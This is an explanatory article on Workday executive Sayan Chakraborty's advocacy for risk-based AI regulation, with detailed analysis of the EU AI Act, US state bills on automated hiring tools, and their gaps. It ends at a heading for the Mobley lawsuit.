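# Sayan Chakraborty and Workday on risk-based AI regulation

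## Who Chakraborty is and what he argued

Sayan Chakraborty is an engineer and software executive who led product and technology at Workday, an American maker of human-resources and finance software, until March 2025. For part of that time he also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), an expert committee created by Congress that advises the US president on AI. He favored risk-based regulation, meaning rules that get stricter the more harm an AI system could do in a given use, and he wanted such rules to be compatible across borders. His published statements on the subject are few. Much of what a reader might take for his view comes from Workday's policy staff, who said more about it than he did and continued to do so after he retired.

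### Workday and the trouble with hiring software

Aneel Bhusri and David Duffield founded Workday in 2005. In *Inside Workday CEO Aneel Bhusri's second act*, Nusca (2026) describes the early company as an upstart whose cloud service threatened Oracle, SAP and Microsoft. Workday is now an established Fortune 500 company under pressure from AI. Its revenue growth slowed to 13% in the latest fiscal year, and Bhusri returned as chief executive in February 2026. Employers use its software to run payroll, keep personnel records, close their books and accept job applications. Workday (2025) reported more than 11,000 customer organizations in February 2025, including over 60% of the Fortune 500.

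The job applications are what interest legislators. Laufer (2024), in *Workday's Perspective on AI Regulation at the State-Level*, put the share of US job applications that pass through Workday's platform at nearly one in four. An AI tool does not score or rank all of those. Still, at that scale a fault in one vendor's ranking software could turn away the same kind of applicant at a great many employers at once. A report by the New York State Senate (2026) covers a January hearing at which the chair, Senator Gonzalez, opened with harms that AI had already done in high-risk settings. One of the examples was a class action accusing Workday of discrimination in AI résumé screening. (The report files this under "documented harms", which is generous, since a lawsuit documents an allegation.)

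In all these debates, a consequential decision is one about a person's access to something important, such as a job, credit, housing or health care. An automated decision tool is software that makes such a decision or supplies a score, ranking or recommendation for it. The developer builds the tool and the deployer uses it on people. When a retailer sorts job applicants with Workday's software, Workday is the developer and the retailer is the deployer.

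### From spacecraft to the advisory committee

Chakraborty earned two degrees in aerospace engineering at MIT and began his career at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on interplanetary spacecraft. He also had a part in the early commercialization of GPS, according to Stuff's *Workday's co-president Sayan Chakraborty talks rocket science*. He then spent nearly two decades at start-ups before becoming a vice president at Oracle. He next co-founded GridCraft and, according to a Workday biography, joined Workday when it acquired GridCraft in 2015. Workday (2023) announced his promotion to co-president on February 27, 2023. He retired on February 25, 2025, and his successor was due to start on March 10.

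Chakraborty joined NAIAC on April 14, 2022, when the Commerce Department named 27 experts to three-year terms, as Hunter (2022) reported in *CCC Council Member David Danks Appointed* on the Computing Community Consortium's blog. The department listed his affiliation as Workday. Other members came from Google, Anthropic and the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute. He was still a member on February 22, 2024, when NAIAC (2024) recorded him as absent from a vote at a meeting. His Workday biography, which still gives his title as co-president, describes him as a former member.

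### What he said, and who paid for the page

Chakraborty's earliest and most useful statement is in *Workday's Vision for AI*, a post he wrote on the company's blog about a week after the appointment. He wrote that he was joining the committee "in a personal capacity", but a few paragraphs later he used "we", meaning Workday, to advocate for "risk-based, globally-harmonized approaches to AI governance". He gave two examples: the launch of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary US government guidance on managing AI risks that was then still in preparation, and "a thoughtful approach" with the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. He put his name to the post, so it is fair to hold him to this position. But the one time he stated it outright, he was writing for Workday, which makes it weaker evidence of what he would have said as a private expert.

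On March 23, 2023, he spoke to *Fortune*'s newsletter for finance chiefs, which Workday sponsored. He told Estrada (2023), in *A.I. and machine learning are about to have a breakout moment*, that Workday's approach meant "keeping humans in control of all decisions". Asked about NAIAC, he said he was not at liberty to discuss its work or speak for it. He said Europe had "embraced a risk-based approach to A.I. governance", but did not quite endorse that approach.

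That November he gave a keynote and joined a panel at Workday Rising EMEA, the company's conference in Barcelona. The trade press covered both. UNLEASH's *Workday co-president* (2023) quotes him as saying that humans should be "in the driver's seat". The CFO's *Responsible AI?* quotes him on the need to weigh AI's potential against "the responsibility we have towards society", and on Workday having "always been engaged with regulators or regulation". The fullest text of the keynote appeared on TechCentral, a South African site, as promoted content that Workday paid for. It is dated February 2, 2024, more than two months after the event, but places the speech "this week".

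Chakraborty made his most pointed remark on responsibility in an undated interview on CIO's website, written after the White House issued its 2023 executive order on AI. He said technology providers have traditionally thought their responsibility ended once they delivered a product, and "that cannot be the approach here". He argued that vendors have to build in guardrails and auditing capabilities so that customers can see how and where people are using the AI. This interview is marketing too. It closes by inviting readers to learn about Workday's platform, and CIO's *Machine Learning* page for the same hub carries a "Sponsored by" label above a list of articles that includes Workday's own.

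Chakraborty also addressed AI regulation in a short video and a lesson, both undated but from his time as co-president. According to Workday's summary of the video, *Why Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, AI carries considerable risks "if not regulated properly", and Chakraborty discusses why regulation matters for ethical and transparent use. He presented the lesson, *Regulatory and Business Implications of AI*, for *MIT Sloan Management Review* with Jorja Jackson, Workday's vice president for legal and regulatory affairs. According to its outline, the lesson explains why AI needs regulating and how various countries were going about it. The summary and outline establish that he publicly favored regulating AI, but they do not give his reasons.

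Kathy Pham, who was NAIAC's executive director before she became Workday's vice president of AI, recalled in Tech Brew's *How Workday evaluates whether AI is up to a task* (2024) that Chakraborty brought a "very practical, honest approach" to the committee about what AI can and cannot do. She contrasted him with people who wanted AI in everything and people who wanted it in nothing. By then she worked for the company he helped run, so she was not an independent source.

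### Web models and "enterprise" models

Chakraborty's Barcelona keynote was mainly about two ways of building large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and less about law. Some companies train these models on huge amounts of text scraped from the internet. Chakraborty called that process opaque, because outsiders do not fully know what went in, and said the resulting models reflect the good and the bad of the web. According to TechCentral, the problems he listed were bias, false answers ("hallucinations"), misinformation, cyberattacks and the environmental cost of the computing. He said Workday instead used "enterprise LLMs", which learn from data whose source and owner the company knows, with privacy and security rules already attached. He added that "grounding", which generally means tying a model's answers to trusted records, would keep the output truthful. He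 used payroll to illustrate the accuracy required, since nobody accepts a payroll run that is semi-accurate.

Part of this argument is convincing. A company that knows where its data came from can answer questions about ownership and consent that a company scraping the web often cannot. Knowing the source also makes it possible to give customers control over how their data is used, and Pham told Tech Brew that Workday lets customers decide what it may train on. Grounding should also reduce invented facts.

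A model can be biased even when its training data is accurate and lawfully held. If an employer's managers spent ten years passing over older applicants, a model trained on those hiring records to predict who gets hired will learn to pass them over too. Checking the data's ownership and accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the records are a true account of unfair decisions. The payroll comparison obscures this, since a payslip can be checked against a correct figure and a shortlist can't. The article in CIO concedes the general point in its own text, saying that algorithms are only as good as training data "which may contain errors or bias", and The CFO makes the point about recruitment in particular. Known provenance does help, because a developer that holds the records can test them for skewed outcomes. Chakraborty cited no such test in Barcelona, and UNLEASH's *AI regulation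 is like the movie Everything Everywhere All At Once*, written by a reporter who attended, treats the superiority of enterprise models as his claim.

The contrast also fits poorly with risk-based regulation, which classifies models by how people use them rather than by how a company made them. Under a risk-based rule, an enterprise model that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if its training data is clean, while a web-trained model that suggests newsletter names is not.

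### The argument for regulating by use

The remarks of Chakraborty and his colleagues fit together into an argument, though they have not set it out premise by premise. It starts from the claim that harm depends on how AI is used. UNLEASH reported that in Barcelona Chakraborty described language models as close to a general problem solver and told reporters that few technologies apply so broadly. The same model can draft a job advertisement, where a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, and rank the applicants, where a mistake can keep someone from getting a job.

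Chandler Morse, Workday's chief corporate affairs officer, gave a more everyday example on a Workday podcast recorded after Chakraborty had left. He imagined Netflix wrongly concluding that a viewer of *Peaky Blinders* would like *Downton Abbey*, and asked whether that error matters as much as one made by a hiring tool. Pham's example in Tech Brew comes from Workday's own products. If software misreads a receipt on an expense claim, someone fixes it, but the damage is much harder to undo when the error affects the pay of someone who lives paycheck to paycheck.

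If a legislature wrote one rule for all of these uses and made it strict enough for hiring, the maker of the receipt scanner would have to produce tests and paperwork for a product that can barely hurt anyone. If the rule were light enough for the receipt scanner, it would give job applicants very little protection. Any single level of strictness is wrong for most of the uses it covers, so the duties should depend on the use. The comparison between Netflix and hiring shows only that uses at opposite ends of the scale deserve different treatment, which hardly anyone disputes. It doesn't show how to treat the uses in between.

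Rules based on decisions about jobs, credit and housing would also miss several dangers on Chakraborty's own Barcelona list, because those dangers are not tied to any particular workplace use. Cyberattacks and misinformation come from people whom no employer supervises, and training a model harms the environment before anyone deploys it. In his reported remarks, Chakraborty does not say what should address these dangers.

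The larger difficulty is that somebody has to classify each use correctly. Pham described four levels in Workday's internal system, which are low, medium, high and unacceptable, and said that a high rating means extra safeguards, not a ban. Workday does decline to build workplace surveillance tools. According to techUK's *How Workday has built a governance regime for Responsible AI* (2024), a guest article by Workday, product managers answer a series of questions when they conceive a new AI project, and their answers determine its sensitivity level and the guidelines that apply. Product managers know their products best, but they also want to ship them, and a lower rating means less work. Workday has a partial check on this in Kelly Trindel, its chief responsible AI officer at the time of the Barcelona conference, who reported to the chief compliance officer and so, as UNLEASH noted, worked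 independently of the product teams.

Pham said that Workday's software may surface relevant skills for an opening but that the customer always makes the final decision. But if a recruiter with 400 applications opens only the 20 that best match the suggested skills, the match has decided the outcome for the other 380 applicants. Whether the tool is a low-risk aid or an instrument of consequential decisions therefore depends on how the recruiter uses it, which the developer may never see. Chakraborty's point about vendors staying responsible after delivery matters most here, because a classification made at the design stage can become wrong once a customer starts using the product. The auditing capabilities he asked for are one way to detect this.

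### The company's fuller statement

The detailed policy proposals come from the company. *Towards Trusted Innovation*, Workday's four-page paper on US AI policy from June 2023, names no individual author and does not mention Chakraborty. In it, Workday asks lawmakers to focus on consequential decisions and to treat tools that replace human judgment more strictly than tools with a human in the loop, where a person reviews the AI's output and makes the final decision. Workday favors impact assessments, which are written reviews of a tool's risks and safeguards, usually by the company that builds or uses it. It opposes requiring third-party audits, which are examinations by an outside body against set criteria, until technical and professional standards exist. The paper also covers the NIST framework, separate duties for developers and deployers, cooperation between countries, technical standards,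 and hiring by skills.

Chakraborty's own statements overlap with perhaps half of this.

| Position in Workday's June 2023 paper | Chakraborty's own record |
|---|---|
| Regulate according to risk | Yes, in the 2022 post, as "we" |
| Support the NIST framework | Yes, in the same post |
| Make rules compatible across countries | Yes, in the same post |
| Go easier on tools with a human in the loop | He said humans should control decisions, as a principle for Workday's products; no known statement on a legal distinction |
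| Divide duties between developer and deployer | In part: he said vendors stay responsible after delivery |
| Encourage skills-based hiring | Yes, to UNLEASH in Barcelona, as a goal for employers |
| Concentrate on consequential decisions | No known statement |
| Rely on impact assessments | No known statement |
| Hold off on third-party audit requirements | No known statement |

The human-in-the-loop row is the easiest to misread. When Chakraborty told *Fortune* that humans stay in control of all decisions, he was describing how Workday designs software. The paper uses that design principle as a reason to place fewer legal requirements on such software, but a company can follow the principle without drawing that conclusion. The auditing capabilities he mentioned to *CIO* are product features, and his mention of them does not show whether he thought an outside auditor should inspect the product.

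He has made no known public statement on any US state bill or on a federal AI law. He endorsed risk-based regulation but is not on record explicitly criticizing blanket regulation.

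## The EU AI Act and Workday's part in it

When Chakraborty wrote in 2022 of Workday's support for "a thoughtful approach" to the EU's AI Act, the Act was a proposal about a year old. It entered into force on August 1, 2024, and covers American companies that sell AI in the EU, including Workday. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. The Act is therefore a good place to see how risk-based regulation works when companies have to obey it.

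### How the Act sorts AI

The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU regulates AI systems mainly according to their use. Since February 2025, it has banned a short list of practices. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons.

High-risk uses are legal but carry heavy obligations. Some involve products, such as lifts and medical devices, that already need safety checks. The rest are listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* explains that the employment entry covers both recruitment and the management of people already at work. Recruitment includes targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Management includes promotion, dismissal,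 monitoring and allocating tasks according to behavior or personal traits.

The Act also imposes transparency duties. For instance, people must know when they are talking to a chatbot, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose it. A spam filter fits none of these categories, so almost no duties apply to it.

The Act places most of the duties for high-risk systems on the "provider", its word for the developer. Before selling CV-screening software in the EU, a provider must run a risk-management process, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and design the product so that a person can oversee it. It must also register the product in an EU database and keep monitoring its performance after the sale. Chakraborty similarly argues that a vendor's responsibility doesn't end at delivery.

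An employer that deploys a high-risk system has less to do than the provider. It must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. It must also inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work, as WTW's *EU comprehensive AI Act includes obligations for employers* (2025) notes. A large company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

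The provider of a hiring tool checks its own product against the Act's requirements, and no outside body has to inspect it first. A recital, or explanatory paragraph, in the European Union's 2026 amending law confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems for which outside assessors have a role. Kelly-Lyth's *The AI Act and Algorithmic Management* criticized the lack of external supervision while the Act was still a proposal. Self-assessment suits Workday, which objected to early audit requirements in the US.

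### A tool that ranks CVs

Suppose a vendor sells software that scores each of 400 CVs for fit with a job and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can ignore the list and makes every decision. The vendor wants to know whether the software is a high-risk system.

The Act applies to a hiring tool only if the tool is an AI system, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Software that has learned to score CVs qualifies, but a filter that only applies a rule someone wrote, such as rejecting anyone without a driving license, probably does not.

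Classification then depends on the purpose that the provider gives the tool in its manuals, contracts and advertising. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would not let a provider avoid high-risk classification by excluding hiring in its terms of service if its sales material promotes that use. The guidelines are not binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* treats them as a strong sign of how the Commission will act and notes that national authorities are expected to follow them. A product sold for ranking job applicants plainly falls within the recruitment entry in Annex III.

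Article 6(3) offers a way out. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. To qualify, it must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
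- perform a task that only prepares for an assessment

The vendor could not rely on the last of these by arguing that the ranking only prepares for the recruiter's assessment, because under Article 6(3) a system on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as likely performance at work. Scoring CVs for job fit meets this definition, so the exemption is unavailable however small the tool's role.

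A product that only advises a recruiter is therefore high-risk if it does so by scoring or ranking people. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) likewise says that, under the draft guidelines, software producing "suitability" scores counts even when a human recruiter makes the final decision. A feature that matches applicants to vacancies probably counts too, since ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* includes job-matching among the high-risk examples.

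Workday has taken a different position in the United States, where it wants lighter treatment for tools with a human in the loop. Some state bills go further and cover a tool only if its output is meant to determine the decision (the "controlling factor" test). In the EU, human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk products, and meeting it does not remove a product from that category.

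McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* suggests that a hiring tool with a purely logistical or informational function, which doesn't shape outcomes, is likely to be out of scope or exempt. A provider that relies on the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). It must also register the system. The Commission had proposed dropping that registration duty, as Mondaq's *Employers set to benefit from proposed changes to EU AI Act* reported, but legislators kept it in a simpler form. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, they did so because registration remains crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

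Under the Act, the provider still classifies its own product, so it has the same conflict of interest as Workday has in its internal ratings, although a regulator can demand to see the reasoning. The Act also partly addresses changes in how a product is used after sale. If an employer turns a general chatbot that wasn't high-risk into a system for ranking applicants, the employer can take on the provider's duties.

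### What Workday asked for

Workday says its involvement began in 2019, two years before the Commission published its proposal. In a 2026 post on the Act, it said it had sought a nuanced, risk-based approach, a clearer high-risk scope, alignment with the GDPR and practical rules on matters such as logging. Workday's *The European Parliament votes on the EU AI Act*, from June 2023, adds a more targeted definition of AI to that list. It mentions Chakraborty's seat on NAIAC as one of Workday's policy credentials but attributes no view of the Act to him. That December, in Workday's *EU AI Regulation*, Morse said the company had also given negotiators suggestions on transparency for foundation models, the large models on which other companies build products.

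Public records confirm that Workday took part in the debate over the Act, but not that it changed any clause. In August 2021, Workday (2021) told NIST, the US standards agency, that it had recently sent comments on the Act to the European Commission, and it linked to the Commission's consultation site. This is Workday's own account, though given at the time and to a government agency. In Ireland's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie's *Workday Limited (Workday)* lists an AI panel on June 20, 2023, with Morse, the MEP Deirdre Clune and the Irish minister Ossian Smyth. Another entry at Lobbying.ie lists a meeting between Workday and the MEP Barry Andrews at the European Parliament. Neither entry shows what Workday asked for. Workday's *Public Policy Advocacy Report* (2026) lists memberships in DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope and AmCham EU but gives no figure for lobbying in Brussels.

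The final text met Workday's requests fairly well, though Workday may not have been responsible for the changes. The 2021 proposal treated every use on the Annex III list as high-risk, and its definition of AI covered ordinary statistical and rule-based software. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a version with the changes marked, shows that legislators narrowed the definition and added the Article 6(3) exemption. But recruitment stayed on the list, so a company selling CV rankings gained little from the exemption.

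The Act's fit with the GDPR is mixed. It uses the GDPR's definition of profiling and lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. But both laws apply in full, and an employer may have to work through each for the same tool. The Act also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but it specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so makers of hiring software have considerable freedom over what to record. That freedom is practical for Workday, but less clearly good for a rejected applicant trying to reconstruct what happened.

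### The delay

The duties for Annex III uses were due to apply on August 2, 2026. On June 29 the Council of the EU announced in *Artificial Intelligence* the final approval of a law that moved the date to December 2, 2027. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the date moved because the technical standards and the national systems for governance and assessment were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Official guidance was also late. In 2025 WTW gave February 2, 2026, as the deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems, but the European Commission did not publish its draft guidelines on classifying them until May 19.

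Workday supported the later timetable, arguing that deadlines should follow the availability of standards, and said it still backed a strong Act. On the Workday podcast, Morse also blamed missing standards rather than the requirements themselves. The company wants clearer guidance on high-risk classification and on how the Act and the GDPR interact, and it opposes further AI laws that overlap with the Act. These statements all came after Chakraborty retired, so they don't show what he thought.

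Workday does not name the overlapping laws it refers to. One could be a law on algorithmic management, the use of software to monitor workers and make decisions about them. The European Parliament asked for a proposal, and the Commission made few commitments in its 2026 reply, as Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* reported. A joint industry statement published by DIGITALEUROPE (2025) argued that the AI Act, the GDPR and labor law already form a comprehensive framework.

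Workday also says it already operates at an "EU AI Act-ready standard". It cites its certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and its membership since 2024 of the EU AI Pact, in which companies volunteer to apply parts of the Act early. A company can be well prepared and still want to know which standards a regulator will use, but outsiders can't fully check Workday's claim while those standards are missing. Readiness also has a commercial use. Morse told Techzine, in *Workday is well prepared for the EU AI Act, who will follow?* (2026), that it was one of the "rare ways to differentiate yourself".

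The objection to the delay is that it harms job applicants. ActuIA describes a "void" for HR tools. Until December 2027, a vendor can sell CV-ranking software in the EU without the bias checks, logs or human oversight that the Act will require. The delay postpones protections that unions thought too weak from the start. The European Trade Union Confederation complained in *Commission's proposal for a regulation on Artificial Intelligence* that the 2021 proposal failed to address the workplace, and the German confederation DGB wanted a wider high-risk category for employment.

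Applicants have some protection in the meantime. The GDPR restricts decisions made solely by machine, and discrimination law covers a biased shortlist whatever produced it. Morgan Lewis' *Changes to EU AI Act Deadlines* (2026) notes that employers may also already have duties to inform and consult employees under national labor law. But a rejected applicant who never learns that software ranked the CVs will have trouble using any of these rights. The Act would make the vendor check for bias before selling the software, but applicants must wait another sixteen months for that because officials and standards bodies were late.

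### Duties that apply whatever the use

The Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models doesn't fit the argument for regulating by use. Since August 2025, companies that put new models of this kind, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, on the EU market have had duties that apply however their customers use the models. The provider must generally document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, its provider must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

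The 2021 proposal contained no such chapter. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. In the final recitals, the European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons for regulating models directly. One is that many products may depend on a single model, and the makers of those products can't meet their own duties without knowing what the model can and can't do. The other is that some dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, grow with a model's capabilities and reach and can arise before anyone has chosen a use for it.

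Suppose the CV-ranking vendor built its tool on another company's model, and that model underrates people with gaps in their careers. Every hiring product built on the model may inherit the fault. Vendors could test their own products, and some would notice the problem, but they couldn't inspect the training data or repair the model for everyone else. A purely use-based law would hold the vendors responsible but would place no duties on the company best placed to fix the fault. It would also miss the criminal who uses the model to write malware, since no provider lists that as an intended purpose.

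The model rules also address some of the dangers Chakraborty listed in Barcelona. The training data summary relates to his complaint about opacity, the systemic-risk duties relate to cyberattacks, and the required documentation includes the model's energy consumption. He has made no known statement on this chapter of the Act.

Workday's policy staff welcomed the rules for AI models but described them as narrower than they turned out to be. In December 2023, before the final text existed, Morse wrote in Workday's post that the requirements applied when models "are integrated into high-risk use cases". The final requirements have no such limit. Workday's *Navigating the EU AI Act* explains that the company puts other companies' models into its products. Workday therefore had an interest in the requirements, because it receives documentation that those companies have to write.

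Rules on models can't replace rules on uses, because a model's documentation won't show whether one employer's shortlist is fair, and computing power is a crude measure of danger. The Act therefore regulates both, with different supervisors. The Commission supervises general-purpose models, and under the 2026 amendments its AI Office generally also supervises systems that a company builds on its own model. National authorities still supervise a hiring tool that Workday builds on someone else's model, so Workday, which has asked for consistent enforcement, could face a different supervisor in each of the 27 member states.

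## State bills on automated decisions and the Mobley lawsuit

Workday commented on the EU AI Act, which others drafted, but in the United States it wrote a model state bill itself. The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI* reports that the bill, marked confidential, had spread among lawmakers and their aides by early 2024. Chakraborty was co-president at the time, but Morse and other policy staff promoted Workday's state proposals in public.

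### The model bill

The model relied on impact assessments instead of outside audits and gave workers no right to sue. Public officials would enforce it, and in the California version these were the attorney general and the state's Civil Rights Department. The bill covered a tool only if a company had developed and marketed it, or modified it, to be "the controlling factor in making a consequential decision".

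Workday also wanted each company's duties to match its role. In slides for state legislators, Laufer assigned impact assessments and risk management to both developers and deployers. The developer would also explain the tool to the deployer, and the deployer would notify the people it used the tool on. Workday reasons that a developer knows how it trained a tool but can't see its customers' data or settings, while the deployer picks the settings and makes the decisions.

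The Record found that bills introduced in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington in January and February 2024 contained language closely resembling the model. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI governance in Rhode Island or Illinois.

Workday's influence is still easier to trace in the state bills than in Brussels. James Maroney, the senator behind Connecticut's bill, said he considered Workday's ideas after its executives sent him the model. Clyde Shavers, a Washington representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies. When Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the California bill, her press release quoted Morse as "pleased to have contributed to its development". Matching text is weaker evidence, because a state could have taken the wording from another state's bill. AB 331, a California bill from 2023, already used the controlling-factor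 test, and Maroney ran a working group of legislators who were trying to align their states' bills.

Morse told Maryland lawmakers in October 2023 that states needed a common model. Chakraborty wanted similar compatibility between countries.

### A thousand applicants

Take a hypothetical employer that receives 1,000 applications for one job. It could set up its software in any of three ways.

| Setup | What happens | Does the controlling-factor test cover it? |
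|---|---|---|
| Automatic rejection | The software rejects 950 applicants and passes 50 to a recruiter | Yes, if a company built and sold the tool, or modified it, to do this |
| Ranking | The software ranks all 1,000 and the recruiter reads only the top 50 | Disputed |
| Score beside every file | The recruiter reads all 1,000 files, each with a score attached | Probably not |

In the first two setups, 950 people miss out without anyone reading their applications. The vendor of the ranking tool can say that it only put the files in order, and that the recruiter was free to open number 51. An applicant ranked 51st can answer that the rank was the whole reason for the rejection. The wording of the test favors the vendor, because it asks what a company built and marketed the tool to do and not what happened at the employer's office. A vendor that advertises "insights for recruiters" might stay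 outside the law even if every customer stops reading at 50. (In the EU the ranking tool would be high-risk whoever made the final choice.)

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 applicants are over 40. A ranking unrelated to age would put about 20 of them in the top 50, but a fault in the software leaves only five. The recruiter may choose fairly among those 50 people and never notice the fault, because most of the evidence for it is in the 950 unread files.

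Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told The Record that the test "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, pointed out that an employer who decided its tool was not a controlling factor wouldn't have to tell workers about it. Without audits, she said, it would be hard to challenge that employer. Cody Venzke of the ACLU objected that workers could not sue under the bills. Workers can already sue over discrimination under existing law, as the case against Workday shows, but the bills gave them no right to sue over the new duties.

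Workday's June 2023 policy paper defends the company's position by arguing that a tool acting alone makes decisions faster and in greater numbers than a person could, and without an informed human's judgment. That is a good reason to regulate automatic rejection more strictly than a score beside every file. It doesn't justify regulating the ranking less strictly than automatic rejection, because the ranking eliminates 950 applications just as quickly and the recruiter judges only the other 50.

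### Who should check the tool

Critics also objected that companies would assess their own tools. Scherer said this creates a conflict of interest, whereas an auditor is at least theoretically impartial. Critics told The Record that attorneys general lack the staff, and often the expertise, to police AI in every workplace.

Workday called impact assessments "tried and tested". Its policy paper notes that the GDPR and several state privacy laws already require them and that, unlike audits, they don't depend on technical standards still in development. Workday saw long-term promise in audits but thought requiring them too early could reduce trust.

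Without agreed criteria, an outside audit may be worth little, and so may a company's assessment of its own tool. Both require deciding which groups to compare and how large a difference matters, and the company has more reason than an outsider to choose lenient criteria. Standards should therefore be written, but their absence in the meantime is a poor reason to prefer the company's own judgment. The auditing capabilities that Chakraborty wanted vendors to supply could be used for either kind of check.

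Neither side asked for the combination in New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. The law requires annual independent bias audits, but only for tools that overrule or outweigh human judgment, a limit that Workday praised. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, the state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The city had misrouted complaints and checked the published audits only superficially. This supports the critics' doubts about public enforcement, but it also suggests that an audit requirement achieves little unless someone checks the audits carefully.

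### What the states enacted

Neither of the California bills that Workday supported became law. Workday had called AB 331 "a promising benchmark", and Morse had praised its 2024 successor, AB 2930. Connecticut's 2024 bill also failed.

Colorado, which was not among the six states, acted first. Its AI Act of May 2024 put duties on both developers and deployers. National Law Review's *Whose Rules Govern the Algorithmic Boss?* (2026) lists risk management programs, annual impact assessments, notice to workers and a duty to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering it. The Act's impact assessments and split duties were close to what Workday had recommended.

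The act never took effect. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green (2026), legislators first postponed it to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it in April, the US Justice Department joined the suit, and a federal judge suspended enforcement. On May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the risk management programs and annual assessments and focuses on notice and disclosure. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Colorado published draft rules in August 2026 and took comments until late October.

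Connecticut succeeded on a later attempt, when Governor Ned Lamont signed SB 5 on May 27, 2026. Mills explains that the law covers technology whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, meaning it "meaningfully alters" the outcome. The hypothetical ranking would probably qualify, because it determines which 50 people the recruiter considers. The score beside every file would qualify only if it changed the recruiter's choices enough. Since October 1, 2026, a Connecticut employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of such technology, though a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias. From October 2027, employers must tell applicants the tool's trade name, its purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyzes and how it assesses that data.

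California's "No Robo Bosses" bill also became law on the second try. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first version, SB 7, on October 13, 2025, as the law firm Fisher Phillips noted. He signed its successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, along with several other worker protections. Unions got seven of the nine AI bills they had pressed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026).

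GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) contains the final text, which applies from July 1, 2027. Employers may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision with the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files, and the employer must notify the worker in writing.

"Primarily" closely resembles "controlling factor", but once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the output or that it followed the rules. This largely answers Tsukayama's objection, since an employer can't escape the law just by describing its tool as advisory. The law's enforcement provisions are closer to Workday's model. Successive bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a worker's right to sue and left enforcement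 to the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, so it wouldn't help the 950 unread applicants, but other California rules might. Epstein Becker Green reports that, under anti-discrimination regulations in force since October 2025, the state's civil rights law applies to systems that make or "facilitate" employment decisions. Separate privacy regulations, which apply to hiring from January 1, 2027, are closer to Workday's test because they cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making.

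| Law | What it covers | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated technology used in consequential decisions | Notice and disclosure | January 2027 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Tools that are a substantial factor in employment decisions | Notice; no "AI defense" | October 2026, with notice to applicants from October 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Discipline and firing | Human corroboration and notice where the employer relies primarily on the tool | July 2027 |
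| Illinois HB 3773 | AI used in employment decisions | No discriminatory effect; notice | January 2026 |
| Texas TRAIGA | AI used with intent to discriminate | Ban on such use | January 2026 |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Hiring and promotion tools that outweigh human judgment | Annual independent audit; notice | Enforced since July 2023 |

Notice is the most common duty in these laws. It is cheaper for companies than an impact assessment, and applicants learn from it that software was involved, but it doesn't require anyone to check whether the software is fair. The impact assessment, Workday's preferred safeguard, has therefore fared worse than its critics feared, and Colorado has replaced it with a weaker one.

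### Mobley v. Workday

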